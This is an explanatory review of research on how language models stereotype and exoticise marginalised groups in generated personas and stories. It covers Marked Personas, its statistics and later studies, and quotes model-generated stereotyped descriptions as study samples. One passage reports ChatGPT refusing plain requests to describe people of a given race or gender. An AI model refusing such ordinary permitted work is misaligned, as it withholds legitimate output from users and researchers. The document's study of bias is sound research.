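# How language models portray marginalised groups: othering, exoticisation and intersectional stereotypes in generated text

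## What counts as a harmful portrayal

People use large language models to write stories, invent characters and prepare lessons, so a good deal of the output is about people. Researchers who compare these texts find recurring differences between descriptions of racial, gender and sexual minorities and descriptions of white men. Much of a minority character's description is about their identity, the praise comes in stock phrases, and some of the women appear mainly as objects of desire. The damage this may do is usually called representational harm, meaning harm that comes from the way a text or image depicts a group.

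In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write personas, which are short descriptions of an imagined person, here in the first person and specified by race and gender. Two of them show the kind of difference at issue. The white man looks in a mirror and reports light blue eyes and pale skin that reddens if he is "not careful" with his sunscreen. The Asian woman has "almond-shaped eyes" that convey strength and wisdom, irises that hold the "secrets" of her ancestry, and a "petite frame" that lets her go through life largely unnoticed.

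Neither text contains an insult, but they treat physical features differently. The man's are only described, along with a minor practical problem he has with the sun, while nearly all of the woman's are used to represent something else. Her eyes represent her character, her irises a lineage, and her build reticence. The reader learns that she belongs to a group but very little else about her. Cheng and colleagues chose the two texts as illustrations from a set of 2,700 and found the same tendency when they compared word frequencies across the whole set.

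### Harm by depiction and harm by denial

Representational harm is easiest to understand in contrast with allocative harm, which occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a flat, from members of a group. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew this distinction in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, and Crawford presented it to a larger audience that year in a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. The four researchers argued that fairness research had concentrated on allocation, while search engines, translators and image taggers mostly do not allocate anything. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that such systems can instead affect what people believe about social groups, and through that the standing of those groups.

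A decision can cause representational harm without causing allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine an algorithm that rates an applicant as a credit risk but still suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but there may still be representational harm if the rating is misleading and makes the applicant think less of themselves.

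For some years researchers tended to treat representational harms as a warning sign of allocative ones. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers often justified work on stereotypes by pointing to later damage, typically in the screening of job applications, that they never measured. Blodgett and colleagues recommended treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, because language is one of the ways societies label groups and keep them in their places.

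The most widely used list of forms comes from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks. They divide representational harm into six:

- **Stereotyping:** attaching generalised traits to a group. Their example is a language model that refers to women doctors as if "doctor" ruled out "woman".
- **Demeaning:** casting a group as lower in status and less worthy of respect. Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans.
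- **Erasing:** leaving a group out, or nearly so. A woman who searches for lesbian weddings gets pictures of straight ones.
- **Alienating:** failing to acknowledge that group membership matters to what is going on. Katzman and colleagues describe software that labels a suffragists' march "people, walking, street".
- **Denying self-identification:** assigning people to a group without asking them, as when a classifier with two genders assigns one to a nonbinary user.
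- **Reifying social categories:** treating a category that people made as a fact of nature. Software that infers gender by measuring a face against a template does this.

Most of these examples come from image taggers, search engines and classifiers, so applying the list to prose takes some adaptation. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh et al., 2026) adopts the six forms for generated stories, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) uses them in a broad survey of the field.

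The boundaries between these forms of harm are not settled. Katzman and colleagues, whose work on image tagging supplied most of the names, count alienation as a kind of erasure. They also class the denial of self-identification as a harm to individuals that can contribute to harms to groups. In practice, fixing one form can cause another. An image tagger that drops all group labels stops reifying the groups and leaves their members less exposed to surveillance or violence, but it also erases the groups and any sign of what their members have been through. Similarly, a model that writes stories can erase a group by never mentioning a character's race, but mentioning it constantly reduces the character to their race.

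### The vocabulary of difference

Linguists call a form *marked* when it carries an extra sign, such as the "-s" in the plural "cats", and *unmarked* when it does not, as in the singular "cat". Later scholars extended the idea to social groups. Speakers treat an unmarked group as the default and leave it unmentioned, while they name a marked group and often explain it. A newspaper that calls one author "a Black novelist" and a white author just "a novelist" is marking the first. Which group is unmarked depends on the setting. Cheng and colleagues used "white" and "man" as their defaults because earlier studies had found both to be unmarked in the web text used to train English-language models.

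Marking a group is not always harmful, and sometimes it brings overdue recognition. *Othering* goes further and depicts the group as essentially different from an assumed "us". An everyday example is when people keep asking a colleague who was born in the same city as everyone else in the office, "but where are you really from?" *Exoticisation* depicts a group as alluring, colourful or strange because of its difference, often as a compliment, as when a stranger tells a woman that her looks are "so exotic". Cheng and colleagues point out that words such as "petite" and "curvy" imply a comparison with an unstated norm.

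*Essentialism* means treating the members of a group as if a few fixed traits defined them. It can be affectionate, as when a grandparent explains everything a boy does with "boys will be boys". Essentialism and othering tend to go together, since it is easier to think of a group as foreign once its members all seem alike.

*Intersectionality*, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the idea that systems such as racism and sexism interact, so that people subject to both can suffer harms that neither would produce alone. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins uses a related term, "controlling image", for a stock picture of a group, such as Black women, that circulates through literature, news and television and helps to justify the group's subordination. An intersectional stereotype attaches to a combination of identities. Shelby and colleagues cite an image search for "unprofessional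 hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. Someone who checked the search engine for racial bias and gender bias separately could easily miss this result.

### How a model comes to write a portrait

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or a piece of one, and adding it to the text. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts the model's internal numbers until it can assign a sensible probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The model chooses each token according to those probabilities. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with suitable answers, and on pairs of answers in which human raters or another model marked one as better. Chien and Danks point out that because models build on statistical regularities, whatever is most common has an advantage, even a narrow one, over every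 alternative. The choice of token usually involves some chance, however, so the same request yields a different persona each time. One bad answer proves little, so researchers collect hundreds or thousands of answers.

What researchers can learn from a model's answers depends on the prompt. An *explicit identity prompt* names the group, as in "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." An *open-ended prompt* leaves a character's race, gender or sexuality to the model. A prompt can also be explicit about one part of identity and open about another. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, analyse replies to a request for a very short story about an American doctor who works an overtime shift in intensive care, which specifies the character's nationality and job but leaves the rest open.

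Explicit prompts show how a model describes a group when asked, but not how often the group would appear unasked. Being told to play an Asian woman may partly explain why a model talks about being one, but Cheng and colleagues' prompts also named the white man's race and gender, and his persona still talked about things like sunscreen. Open-ended prompts are closer to ordinary use and show who appears and in what role. However, researchers have to infer identity from names, pronouns and passing references, and they have no descriptions to study when the model leaves a group out altogether. A finding from one kind of prompt does not necessarily hold for the other.

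### Where the harm lies

Readers can agree that GPT-4 described the two people differently and still disagree about whether the second persona harms anyone. Researchers have located the harm in the content of the text, in its effect on a reader, and in its role in a social hierarchy. Where they locate it determines what would count as evidence of harm.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) classifies harmful portrayals by what a sentence does. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that speaking is a way of doing things. "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose (to make a request) and a result (someone passes the salt). Similarly, a generated sentence can stereotype a group whatever happens afterwards. The paper defines a stereotyping sentence as one that treats the members of a group as alike, sets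 them apart from others, and presents some trait as the sign of a genuine member. A demeaning sentence sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, but makes no claim about who is a genuine member. An erasing sentence makes a social hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

These definitions do not depend on tone. Corvi and colleagues count positive and neutral stereotypes as stereotypes, and they classify a sentence that calls a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity" as demeaning because it reduces people to one flattering trait. If they are right, a model can produce harmful content that contains no unkind words and that a filter for insults will not catch.

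Evidence about content is comparatively cheap. It takes a large sample of texts, written rules for what counts, readers who apply the rules and mostly agree, and matching texts about an unmarked group. This is roughly what the field collects. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, *Measuring What Matters* (2025)

 lists 104 that signal representational harm, most of them mathematical or statistical.

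The rules are the weak point because somebody has to decide what counts as a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people whether any of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically associated with men or women. For 13 objects, including the handbag and the necktie, more than half of those asked said yes. For 18 objects, including the keyboard, nobody did. Earlier researchers had treated a system's tendency to detect keyboards in photographs of men as stereotyping, so researchers' intuitions are evidently not a reliable guide to what other people consider a stereotype.

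Chien and Danks define representational harm as changes in a person's thoughts, feelings and mental picture of a group or of themselves that may go on to hurt someone. Almost all the existing definitions they surveyed rested on observable behaviour, so they call these "behaviorist". They think content is the wrong basis for a definition, partly because people reason about what they read, so exposure to a stereotype does not guarantee belief in it. A biased text may also reflect an inequality without adding to it. And some unflattering associations may be permissible. A system that links low education to low creditworthiness could be describing the economy accurately, and hiding the link might put people into loans without the support they need.

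This account requires much stronger evidence. The cleanest design is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different texts and then compares the groups. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment with image-search errors, separating *pragmatic* harm (changed beliefs, attitudes or behaviour) from *experiential* harm (feeling bad). They found a good deal of experiential harm but little immediate sign of pragmatic harm. Chien and Danks suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as those on social anxiety or regret over decisions. They concede that people would have to answer before and after using a system, that constant surveys would drive users away, and that some effects might take years or decades to show.

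*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes adding a separate category of effect, "aspirational harm", which is a narrowing of the futures that people can imagine for themselves. The category may not be separate, since Chien and Danks already include a reduction in the options a person considers. In their example, a chatbot names only men when asked about famous soccer stars, which might lead a girl who plays to expect less from the sport.

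If harm depends entirely on readers' reactions, the same persona could be harmless to one reader and harmful to another, and a developer could not check a model before release by examining its output. Avoiding hurt feelings also does not always make software fairer. Wang and colleagues found that men were more bothered when software wrongly detected cosmetics on men than when it made the same error on women, but few people would conclude that the software should follow the stereotype that only women wear cosmetics.

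Katzman and colleagues define a representational harm as one that lowers a group's standing in the social hierarchy or helps to keep it low, never as an injury to one particular person. The harm therefore affects every member of the group, including those who never see the text. Corvi and colleagues agree about the hierarchy, and analyse content to identify the sentences that sustain it. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar definition.

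To support a claim about hierarchy, a researcher needs historical or sociological evidence that an image has helped to keep a group subordinate, and evidence that models produce that image more for that group than for others. Both can be obtained. Showing that generated text further entrenches the hierarchy is harder, because a researcher would have to track the group's treatment over time and separate the effect of models from that of film, news and other influences. Corvi and colleagues avoid this problem by holding that any text that reproduces a harmful hierarchy further entrenches it at the moment of generation. This makes true by definition what Chien and Danks want to test, and it is hard to see what observation could count against it. Corvi and colleagues do accept that studying outputs alone can't establish other consequences, such as people withdrawing from public debate.

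Whether the two personas count as harmful depends heavily on the criterion used. Judged by content alone, the white man is also something of a stock figure, and Cheng and colleagues found that words such as "blue", "fair" and "pale" distinguish white personas from the others. They treat the woman's portrait differently on historical grounds, because pale skin and blue eyes have long been an ideal, whereas "petite" and "almond-shaped" recall Western media images of Asian women as exotic and submissive. Chien and Danks would ask how the portrait affected the people who read it.

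## How a description sets a group apart, and how this is measured

When Cheng and colleagues asked an older version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to describe an Asian woman, it wrote that she came from "a land of rice fields, tea plantations and pagodas". The same model described a white man who works in an office, plays tennis and has two kids. To test whether contrasts like this happened by chance, the researchers developed a method called Marked Personas. Others have since used it on newer models and other kinds of text.

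### Collecting the personas

Cheng and colleagues combined five racial and ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person) to get 15 groups. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six prompts for each group and collected 15 answers to each prompt from each model, which produced 90 personas per group per model and 2,700 in all. The GPT-3.5 texts date from December 2022 and the GPT-4 texts from May 2023.

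Four of the prompts are plain requests, such as "Describe a Latina woman". In the other two, the writer must not name the group, and in one of these the writer must also convince readers that a member of the group wrote the text. Cheng and colleagues concede that this last wording arguably encourages stereotypes. A writer who has to signal a group without naming it has little to use except common associations. The researchers pooled the answers to all six prompts because they found no statistically significant differences between prompts in the most distinctive words. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 15 answers per group for each prompt, the check could have missed a moderate difference.

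ChatGPT, another OpenAI model, often refused to write the persona unless the prompt told it not to mention the group. Between 67% and 100% of its answers to the four plain prompts contained the phrase "language model", typically in a refusal on the grounds that describing people by race promotes stereotyping. None of its answers to the two indirect prompts contained the phrase.

### Comparing the models with people

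Cheng and colleagues took the prompt about convincing readers from an earlier experiment on people, which also gave them a human comparison. In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and white Americans to describe themselves, and then to write as someone of the other race and the same gender. Generalisations and stereotypes were more common among the white participants. Some of the words that best identified a writer posing as another race were well-known stereotypes.

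Cheng and colleagues compared these human-written texts with the models' personas using two lists of attributes that Americans associate with Black people and with white people. The psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau had published the lists in 2013. Words from the lists made up a larger share of the generated personas than of the human texts. But the people used a wider range of the listed words, while the models used only those that sound neutral or favourable, such as "tall" and "athletic". None of the generated personas contained "criminal", "lazy" or "uneducated", which are all on the list for Black people.

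GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. One white persona begins by saying that a white man is generally "tall and athletic". The list counts both words as Black stereotypes no matter whom they describe, so a bland description of a white man is scored as stereotyping. A fixed list also misses many patterns. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a Black woman, written by GPT-4, whose hair is a "gravity-defying halo" and a "crown" handed down through generations.

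This also weakens the comparison with human writing, because the finding that models stereotype more than people do depends on the same two lists. The comparison covers only Black and white personas. A model that writes mostly about people's looks will also use "tall" more often than a person who writes about their job, even if racial stereotypes influence neither description.

A later study, *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,512 generated personas with human-written answers, using word counts and close reading without depending on those lists. The personas came from GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all 2024 models. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the models gave racial markers disproportionate prominence, overused culturally coded language, and wrote elaborate prose with little story. They call the result "algorithmic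 othering", meaning minority identities become highly visible but less authentic. The direction of the earlier finding therefore seems to hold, even though the lists were a poor way to measure it.

### Finding the distinctive words

Marked Words, the second half of Marked Personas, compares the personas of a marked group with those of an unmarked group and, without using a list of stereotypes, picks out the words that are unusually frequent in the marked group's texts.

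*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows why it is hard to identify the words that distinguish two groups of texts, using speeches on abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. Subtracting one party's percentage for each word from the other's ranks very common words highest, because even a small random variation in their frequency is large in absolute terms. The top "Democratic" word was "to" and the top "Republican" word was "the". Dividing one party's rate by the other's instead favours obscure words. "Bankruptcy" came out as strongly Democratic, apparently because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment about abortion-clinic protesters to a bankruptcy bill.

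Monroe and colleagues solved the problem by dividing the difference in a word's use by the uncertainty of that difference. Suppose a word appears y₁ times in a first set of n₁ words and y₂ times in a second set of n₂ words. Before comparing the sets, the researcher adds A imaginary words to each, of which a are the word in question. Statisticians call this addition a Dirichlet prior. It represents how common the word is in general, and Cheng and colleagues based it on the other texts in their dataset. The calculation is then:

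odds₁ = (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)

odds₂ = (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)

δ = ln(odds₁) − ln(odds₂)

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = δ / σ

The difference in log-odds, δ, is zero if the word is equally common in both sets and positive if it is more common in the first. Its variance, σ², is large for rare words, so a rare word must be much more common in the first set to get a high z. Cheng and colleagues keep a word if z is above 1.96. If there were no difference between the sets, a score that high would occur by chance about one time in 40.

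The imaginary words matter most when a word is rare. By raw counts, a word that appears twice in one set and never in the other is infinitely more typical of the first. Suppose each set has 10,000 real words, and the prior adds 10,000 imaginary ones to each, including one occurrence of this word. Its z-score is then only about 0.95, so the word drops out.

A group defined by race alone, such as Middle Eastern people, is compared only with white people. A group defined by race and gender, such as Latina women, is compared separately with white people and with men, and a word has to pass both comparisons. The following example uses invented counts. Each set contains 10,000 words, and the prior adds 10,000 imaginary words, including 10 occurrences of the word being tested.

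| Word | Latina women | White people | Men | z against white people | z against men | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibrant | 40 | 5 | 8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | kept |
| graceful | 30 | 28 | 6 | 0.2 | 3.1 | dropped |

In the comparison with white people, the odds of "vibrant" are 50/19,950 and 15/19,985, so δ is about 1.21. The variance is 1/50 + 1/15, or about 0.087, and its square root is about 0.29. Dividing 1.21 by 0.29 gives roughly 4.1.

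"Graceful" easily distinguishes personas of Latina women from those of men, but it appears almost as often in white personas, so it reveals little about how the model writes Latina women in particular. The comparison with white people removes such words. The comparison with men removes words that distinguish Latina women from white people but are just as common in personas of men.

The double test can pass words that the model uses for women in general. The white set mixes white women with white men and white nonbinary people, so these words are less frequent in it than in personas of white women alone. Suppose a word appears 30 times per 10,000 words in personas of women of every race and never in anyone else's. The white set would then contain it about 10 times, and with the same prior the word would pass both tests, with z at about 2.5 and 3.9. The problem appears in the published lists,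 where "her" counts as distinctive of Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latina women. A word on the list for Latina women is therefore not necessarily specific to them. A stricter test would compare them with white women and with Latino men.

Words that only just pass the threshold are also less reliable. In a vocabulary of 4,000 words with no real differences, about 100 would exceed 1.96 in a single comparison by chance, although the prior and the second comparison reduce that number. The formula also treats every word as an independent draw. But a persona that uses "vibrant" once may well use it again, and 15 answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is greater than σ. Monroe and colleagues warned that it is unclear what cutoff separates words that matter from words that do not.

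Cheng and colleagues checked their lists with two other methods. One was Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two word distributions differ. The other was a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups. They deleted pronouns and explicit references to race, ethnicity and gender from the personas, then trained a classifier for each group on 80% of them to distinguish that group's personas from all the others. On the remaining 20%, average accuracy was 0.96 for GPT-4's personas and 0.92 for GPT-3.5's.

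These figures may be less impressive than they sound. If accuracy here means the share of correct yes-or-no answers, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time when identifying one group out of 15, 80% for one race out of five and 67% for one gender out of three. Telling the groups apart also doesn't prove stereotyping, since a classifier could recognise a white persona from a mention of freckles. The more useful result is that all three methods picked out many of the same words.

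### What the words have in common

Comparing the lists shows the othering. In GPT-3.5's personas, Asian, Latine and Middle Eastern people each have "culture", "heritage" and either "traditional" or "traditions" among their distinctive words. GPT-4's lists are similar but less uniform, with "heritage" distinctive of Asian, Black and Latine people, "culture" of Latine and Middle Eastern people, and "traditional" of Middle Eastern people. Middle Eastern personas also mention religion disproportionately, with "faith", "religious" and "headscarf" among their words in both models. One of GPT-4's Middle Eastern characters has hair that moves like "the swirling sands of the desert".

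GPT-4's words for white people are mostly about colouring, such as "blue", "fair" and "freckles", while GPT-3.5's include the everyday word "good". On the two prompts it did not refuse, ChatGPT described white people with "hiking", "fishing", "golf", "finance", "marketing" and "weekends". The othering appears across many descriptions, in which the models disproportionately mention heritage for some groups and give white personas hobbies and jobs. A single mention of heritage, which many people care about, is not othering.

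GPT-4's list for white people also contains "or", "could", "might", "can" and "vary". Cheng and colleagues say little about these words, but the words suggest that GPT-4 was more likely to describe white people as varied, with eyes that could be blue or green. If so, it gave the unmarked group a range of appearances while presenting each of the other groups as a single type, which is close to what essentialism means.

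The lists for particular combinations of race and gender also include words about the bodies of Asian women and Latinas and words that praise the resilience of Black women. The words listed for nonbinary people are almost all about gender.

Cheng and colleagues found the pattern in stories as well as self-descriptions. They generated 30 stories about a main character from each group. Apart from names and explicit labels, the only distinctive words they found for the unmarked groups were neutral ones, "town" and "shop". Distinctive words included "village" and "desert" in stories about Middle Eastern characters, and "martial arts" in stories about Asian characters.

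Later models produce much the same vocabulary. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied Marked Words to five models with publicly downloadable weights, released in 2024 or early 2025: two Llama models from Meta, two OLMo 2 models and Google's Gemma 3. They used the same 15 groups and asked for self-descriptions and social media bios. The table compares some of these models' words for men with some of GPT-4's words for each racial group as a whole.

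| Group | GPT-4, 2023 (Cheng and colleagues) | Men in five open models, 2025 (Lutz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, traditional, religious, culture | hospitality, faith, ancient, heritage |
| Asian | heritage, smooth, golden, Chinese | respect, heritage, martial, traditional |
| Latine or Hispanic | roots, heritage, family, music | proud, Spanish, family, salsa |
| Black | community, strength, powerful, rich | African, community, resilience, justice |
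| White | blue, fair, blonde, freckles | outdoor, straightforward, computer, beer |

The newer models also stereotype white men, describing them as outdoor types who like beer and have a computer. But none of the ten most frequent marked words for white men concerns their ancestry, their religion or their relationship to being white.

Lutz and colleagues also found that, although all their prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. A comparison of English words would not be designed to catch this form of othering. They connect it with the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, in which people treat members of a minority as outsiders no matter how long their families have lived in a country.

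### Whether the prompt creates the pattern

A sceptic could reply that the descriptions mention race because the prompts did. If a prompt asks for "a Middle Eastern man" and specifies nothing else, it would be strange for the model to leave out the only detail it was given. The prompts also labelled white people as white, which is a good but incomplete answer to this objection. People seldom specify that a character is white, so the label may not carry the same suggestion that race is the point of the request.

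Researchers can test the objection by adding a condition in which the prompt names no race. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) did this in *Marked Pedagogies*, a study of feedback on school essays. They gave 600 essays by American eighth-graders to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models) and asked for comments that would help the student revise. For the same essays, the prompt sometimes contained no information about the student and sometimes said that the student was Black, Hispanic, Asian or white. Using the Marked Words formula, the researchers identified the 20 words most distinctive of feedback to students described as Black, including "experience", "perspective", "diverse" and "systemic", and measured how much of each comment consisted of these words.

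With no race in the prompt, the 20 words made up about 1.0% of the feedback, not counting function words and words from the essay topics. Describing the student as white raised the share by 0.35 percentage points, or 34%, while describing the student as Black raised it by 1.87 points, or 180%. Tan and colleagues also found that the label "Hispanic" had roughly six times the effect of the label "white" on the words distinctive of Hispanic students, and that the label "Asian" had roughly four times the effect of "white" on those distinctive of Asian students. Mentioning any race brings out some identity language, but on these figures that accounts for only about a fifth of the effect of the label "Black".

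That fifth needs some caution, because Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words for being more common in feedback to Black students than to white ones, and then measured them in the same feedback. This guaranteed the direction of the gap, although not its size. The procedure did not determine where feedback with no stated race would fall, and in these four models at least, it fell much closer to the feedback for white students. This result bears on another weakness of Marked Personas, acknowledged by Cheng and colleagues, which is that the researcher has to decide in advance which group is the default.

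Lutz and colleagues addressed the objection differently, by varying how the prompt conveyed the identity. Some prompts stated it outright ("a Hispanic woman"), some used a form-like description ("a person of gender 'female'"), and some implied it with a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"). They also varied the framing by telling the model to be the person, telling it to think of the person, or giving it the start of an interview in which the person had already answered questions about race and gender.

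In all five models, surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words. The result for surnames fits the sceptic's view that explicit group labels prompt this vocabulary, but it could also arise because a model may not recognise the group a name is meant to signal. For example, the surname Jeanbaptiste, which is common among Black Americans, produced a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" who was a history enthusiast from Paris. Tan and colleagues also tried names alone and found weaker and less consistent effects than with explicit labels.

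The interview result is more informative because the models had the same explicit information about the person's race and gender as they did with other prompts, yet wrote fewer marked words. Naming an identity therefore does not by itself make a model emphasise it. The number of marked words depends on the prompt as well as the model, so counts from studies that use different prompts cannot be compared as if they measured a fixed property of the model.

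### From distinctive words to harm

Statistics can't show whether a difference in wording is harmful. Cheng and colleagues base that judgement mainly on American scholarship about media and race. Scholars of film and television have criticised portrayals that equate Arabs with Muslims, and Edward Said argued in *Orientalism* that Western writers romanticised the East as the opposite of the West in ways that helped justify empire. This scholarship helps explain why a list containing "headscarf", "faith" and "desert" looks like an old stereotype, but a reader in Cairo might find the headscarf unremarkable and object to something else.

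There is disagreement about how much descriptions of different groups should differ. Lutz and colleagues argue that models should not vary self-descriptions by race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart on that basis. By that standard, nearly any long list of marked words is a bad sign, though they accept that not every marked word reflects a stereotype. One could also argue that a model should mention heritage about as often as members of the group do when they describe themselves. That standard seems fairer to people who value their heritage, but applying it requires human-written descriptions from every group, and Kambhatla and colleagues collected them for only two.

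A high z means that a word reliably separates the groups, not that it is common. A word found in only a minority of one group's personas can have a high z if it is almost absent from the others. The presence of "religious" on the list for Middle Eastern people therefore doesn't show that most of their personas are devout.

Individual words can also vary even when the theme stays the same. Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis for each of two essay topics, community service and a supposed face on Mars. For racial and gender labels, the most distinctive words overlapped by only 24% to 38% between the two topics. They judged many of the unmatched words to be near-synonyms, which is plausible but relies on the researchers' interpretation.

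One way to depend less on the judgement of a few researchers is to ask a larger group of people. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated stories, points out that Marked Personas used only English, two OpenAI models and no human ratings. *StereoTales* covers ten languages and 23 models, and 247 people in the UK rated the associations it found, with about eight ratings per association. These ratings still reflect the judgement of people in only one country.

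Ratings of isolated associations still leave out the surrounding text. A character who says she is tired of being asked about her heritage adds one to the count for "heritage", as does a character who talks about nothing else. Shomir Wilson, a co-author of *A Tale of Two Identities*, argues in a Penn State announcement that audits should go beyond detecting words and assess context and narrative depth. He also wants the communities portrayed to help check the personas against their own experience.

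## Exotic and sexualised portrayals of women of colour

GPT-4's distinctive words for Latina women include "vibrant", "rhythm" and "curvaceous". Its words for Asian women include "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped", and those for Middle Eastern women include "hijab", "modest" and "adorned". Cheng and colleagues criticise these words because they resemble much older portrayals of women from these groups, though many women would use some of the words about themselves.

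### The older images

Frances Aparicio and Susana Chávez-Silverman edited *Tropicalizations* (1997), a collection of essays on how English-speaking American culture has portrayed Latin America and Latinos. They use "tropicalise" to mean attaching a set of traits, images and values to a group and repeating them in official documents, histories, literature and the media. This definition isn't specifically sexual, but the sexual element is clearer in *Dangerous Curves* (2010), Isabel Molina-Guzmán's book on Latina bodies in the media, which Cheng and colleagues cite for their account of tropicalism. In that account, brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music merge into a single sexualised "Latin" type, usually with a hot temperament. The type isn't tied to any particular country, so a woman from the cold highlands of Bolivia and a woman from Havana are portrayed in the same way.

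For Asian and Middle Eastern women, the relevant tradition is Orientalism, the romanticised picture of the East in Western writing that Edward Said criticised. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, stress Said's point that this writing "creates the Orient" for Western readers, because they come to see its stock details as ordinary life there. GPT-4's words for Middle Eastern people include "ancient", "bustling", "marketplace", "gold" and "sands". One of its Middle Eastern characters wears eyeliner as "a nod to ancient Egyptian royalty".

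The stereotype of East Asian women also includes sexual availability. Chang (2015), in *Feminism in Yellowface*, describes a stereotype of the "exotic, demure, and sexually available" Asian woman, which became popular in the mid-twentieth century through Suzie Wong, a fictional Hong Kong prostitute. For the docility in this image, Cheng and colleagues cite Aki Uchida's 1998 article on the "orientalization" of Asian women in America. In 1989, Renee Tajima had already distinguished the stock character of the Lotus Blossom, who is passive, self-sacrificing and devoted to a white man, from that of the Dragon Lady, who is domineering and seductive.

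Asian American women still meet this image in daily life. *You're So Exotic Looking* (Azhar, Alvarez and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,156 tweets from 2016 and 2017 in which Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders described discrimination. Two of its six themes were that others see the women as exotic and overtly sexual, and that others expect them to be passive. *Intersectional discrimination and its impact on Asian American women's mental health*, a review of earlier research, found exoticisation, hypersexualisation or fetishisation in 11 of 15 interview-based and similar studies. Some women reported comments about their "doll-like" looks. These studies all set out to collect experiences of discrimination, so they indicate what form it takes but not how common it is.

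### Matching the words to the images

The words for Latina women match most of the tropicalist stereotype. "Vibrant" suggests colour, "rhythm" suggests music, and "curves" and "curvaceous" describe the body. The classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained as a check also relied on "caramel" and "sunkissed" to identify Latina personas from GPT-4, and on "passionate", "dancing" and "spicy" for those from GPT-3.5. It is unclear from a word list alone whether "spicy" describes food or temperament.

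The vocabulary for Asian women mostly describes smallness and fineness, with words like "petite", "delicate", "frame" and "silky". "Smooth" is distinctive of Asian people as a whole in GPT-4's personas and of Asian women in particular in ChatGPT's. Docility appears more in the generated texts than in the word lists. An older version of GPT-3.5 described an Asian woman as "polite and reserved", and a persona from the later version is "quiet and unassuming", although the same sentence also makes her a passionate advocate for social justice. These descriptions resemble the Lotus Blossom stereotype, but nothing on the lists resembles the Dragon Lady.

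The words associated with Middle Eastern women include terms for clothing and modest dress, such as "abaya" (a long, loose robe), "headscarf", "covered" and "modesty", and decorative terms such as "intricate" and "patterns". This portrayal is arguably exotic but hardly sexualised, so Cheng and colleagues' phrase "hypersexualization of minoritized women" fits this group poorly.

The table compares GPT-4's words with those that Lutz and colleagues found in five open models.

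| Group | GPT-4, 2023 (Cheng and colleagues) | Five open models, 2025 (Lutz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Latina or Hispanic women | vibrant, rhythm, curves, curvaceous | vibrant, proud, warm, heritage |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, abaya, modest, adorned | faith, traditions, modernity, independent |

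The words for Asian women barely change, but the newer lists contain nothing about Latinas' figures or Middle Eastern women's clothing. This may be a real improvement, but Lutz and colleagues published only the ten most frequent marked words for each group, pooled across nine types of prompt, so "curvaceous" could still appear lower in the full ranking. They also tested no OpenAI models, so the table can't show whether GPT changed.

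The clothing still appears in some models' output. *VisBias* (2025) found "hijab" among the frequent words in descriptions of Middle Eastern people by five models that handle both images and text, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is weaker evidence than a persona written without a picture, because a model describing a picture may be reporting what someone in it is wearing.

### What separate tests for race and gender miss

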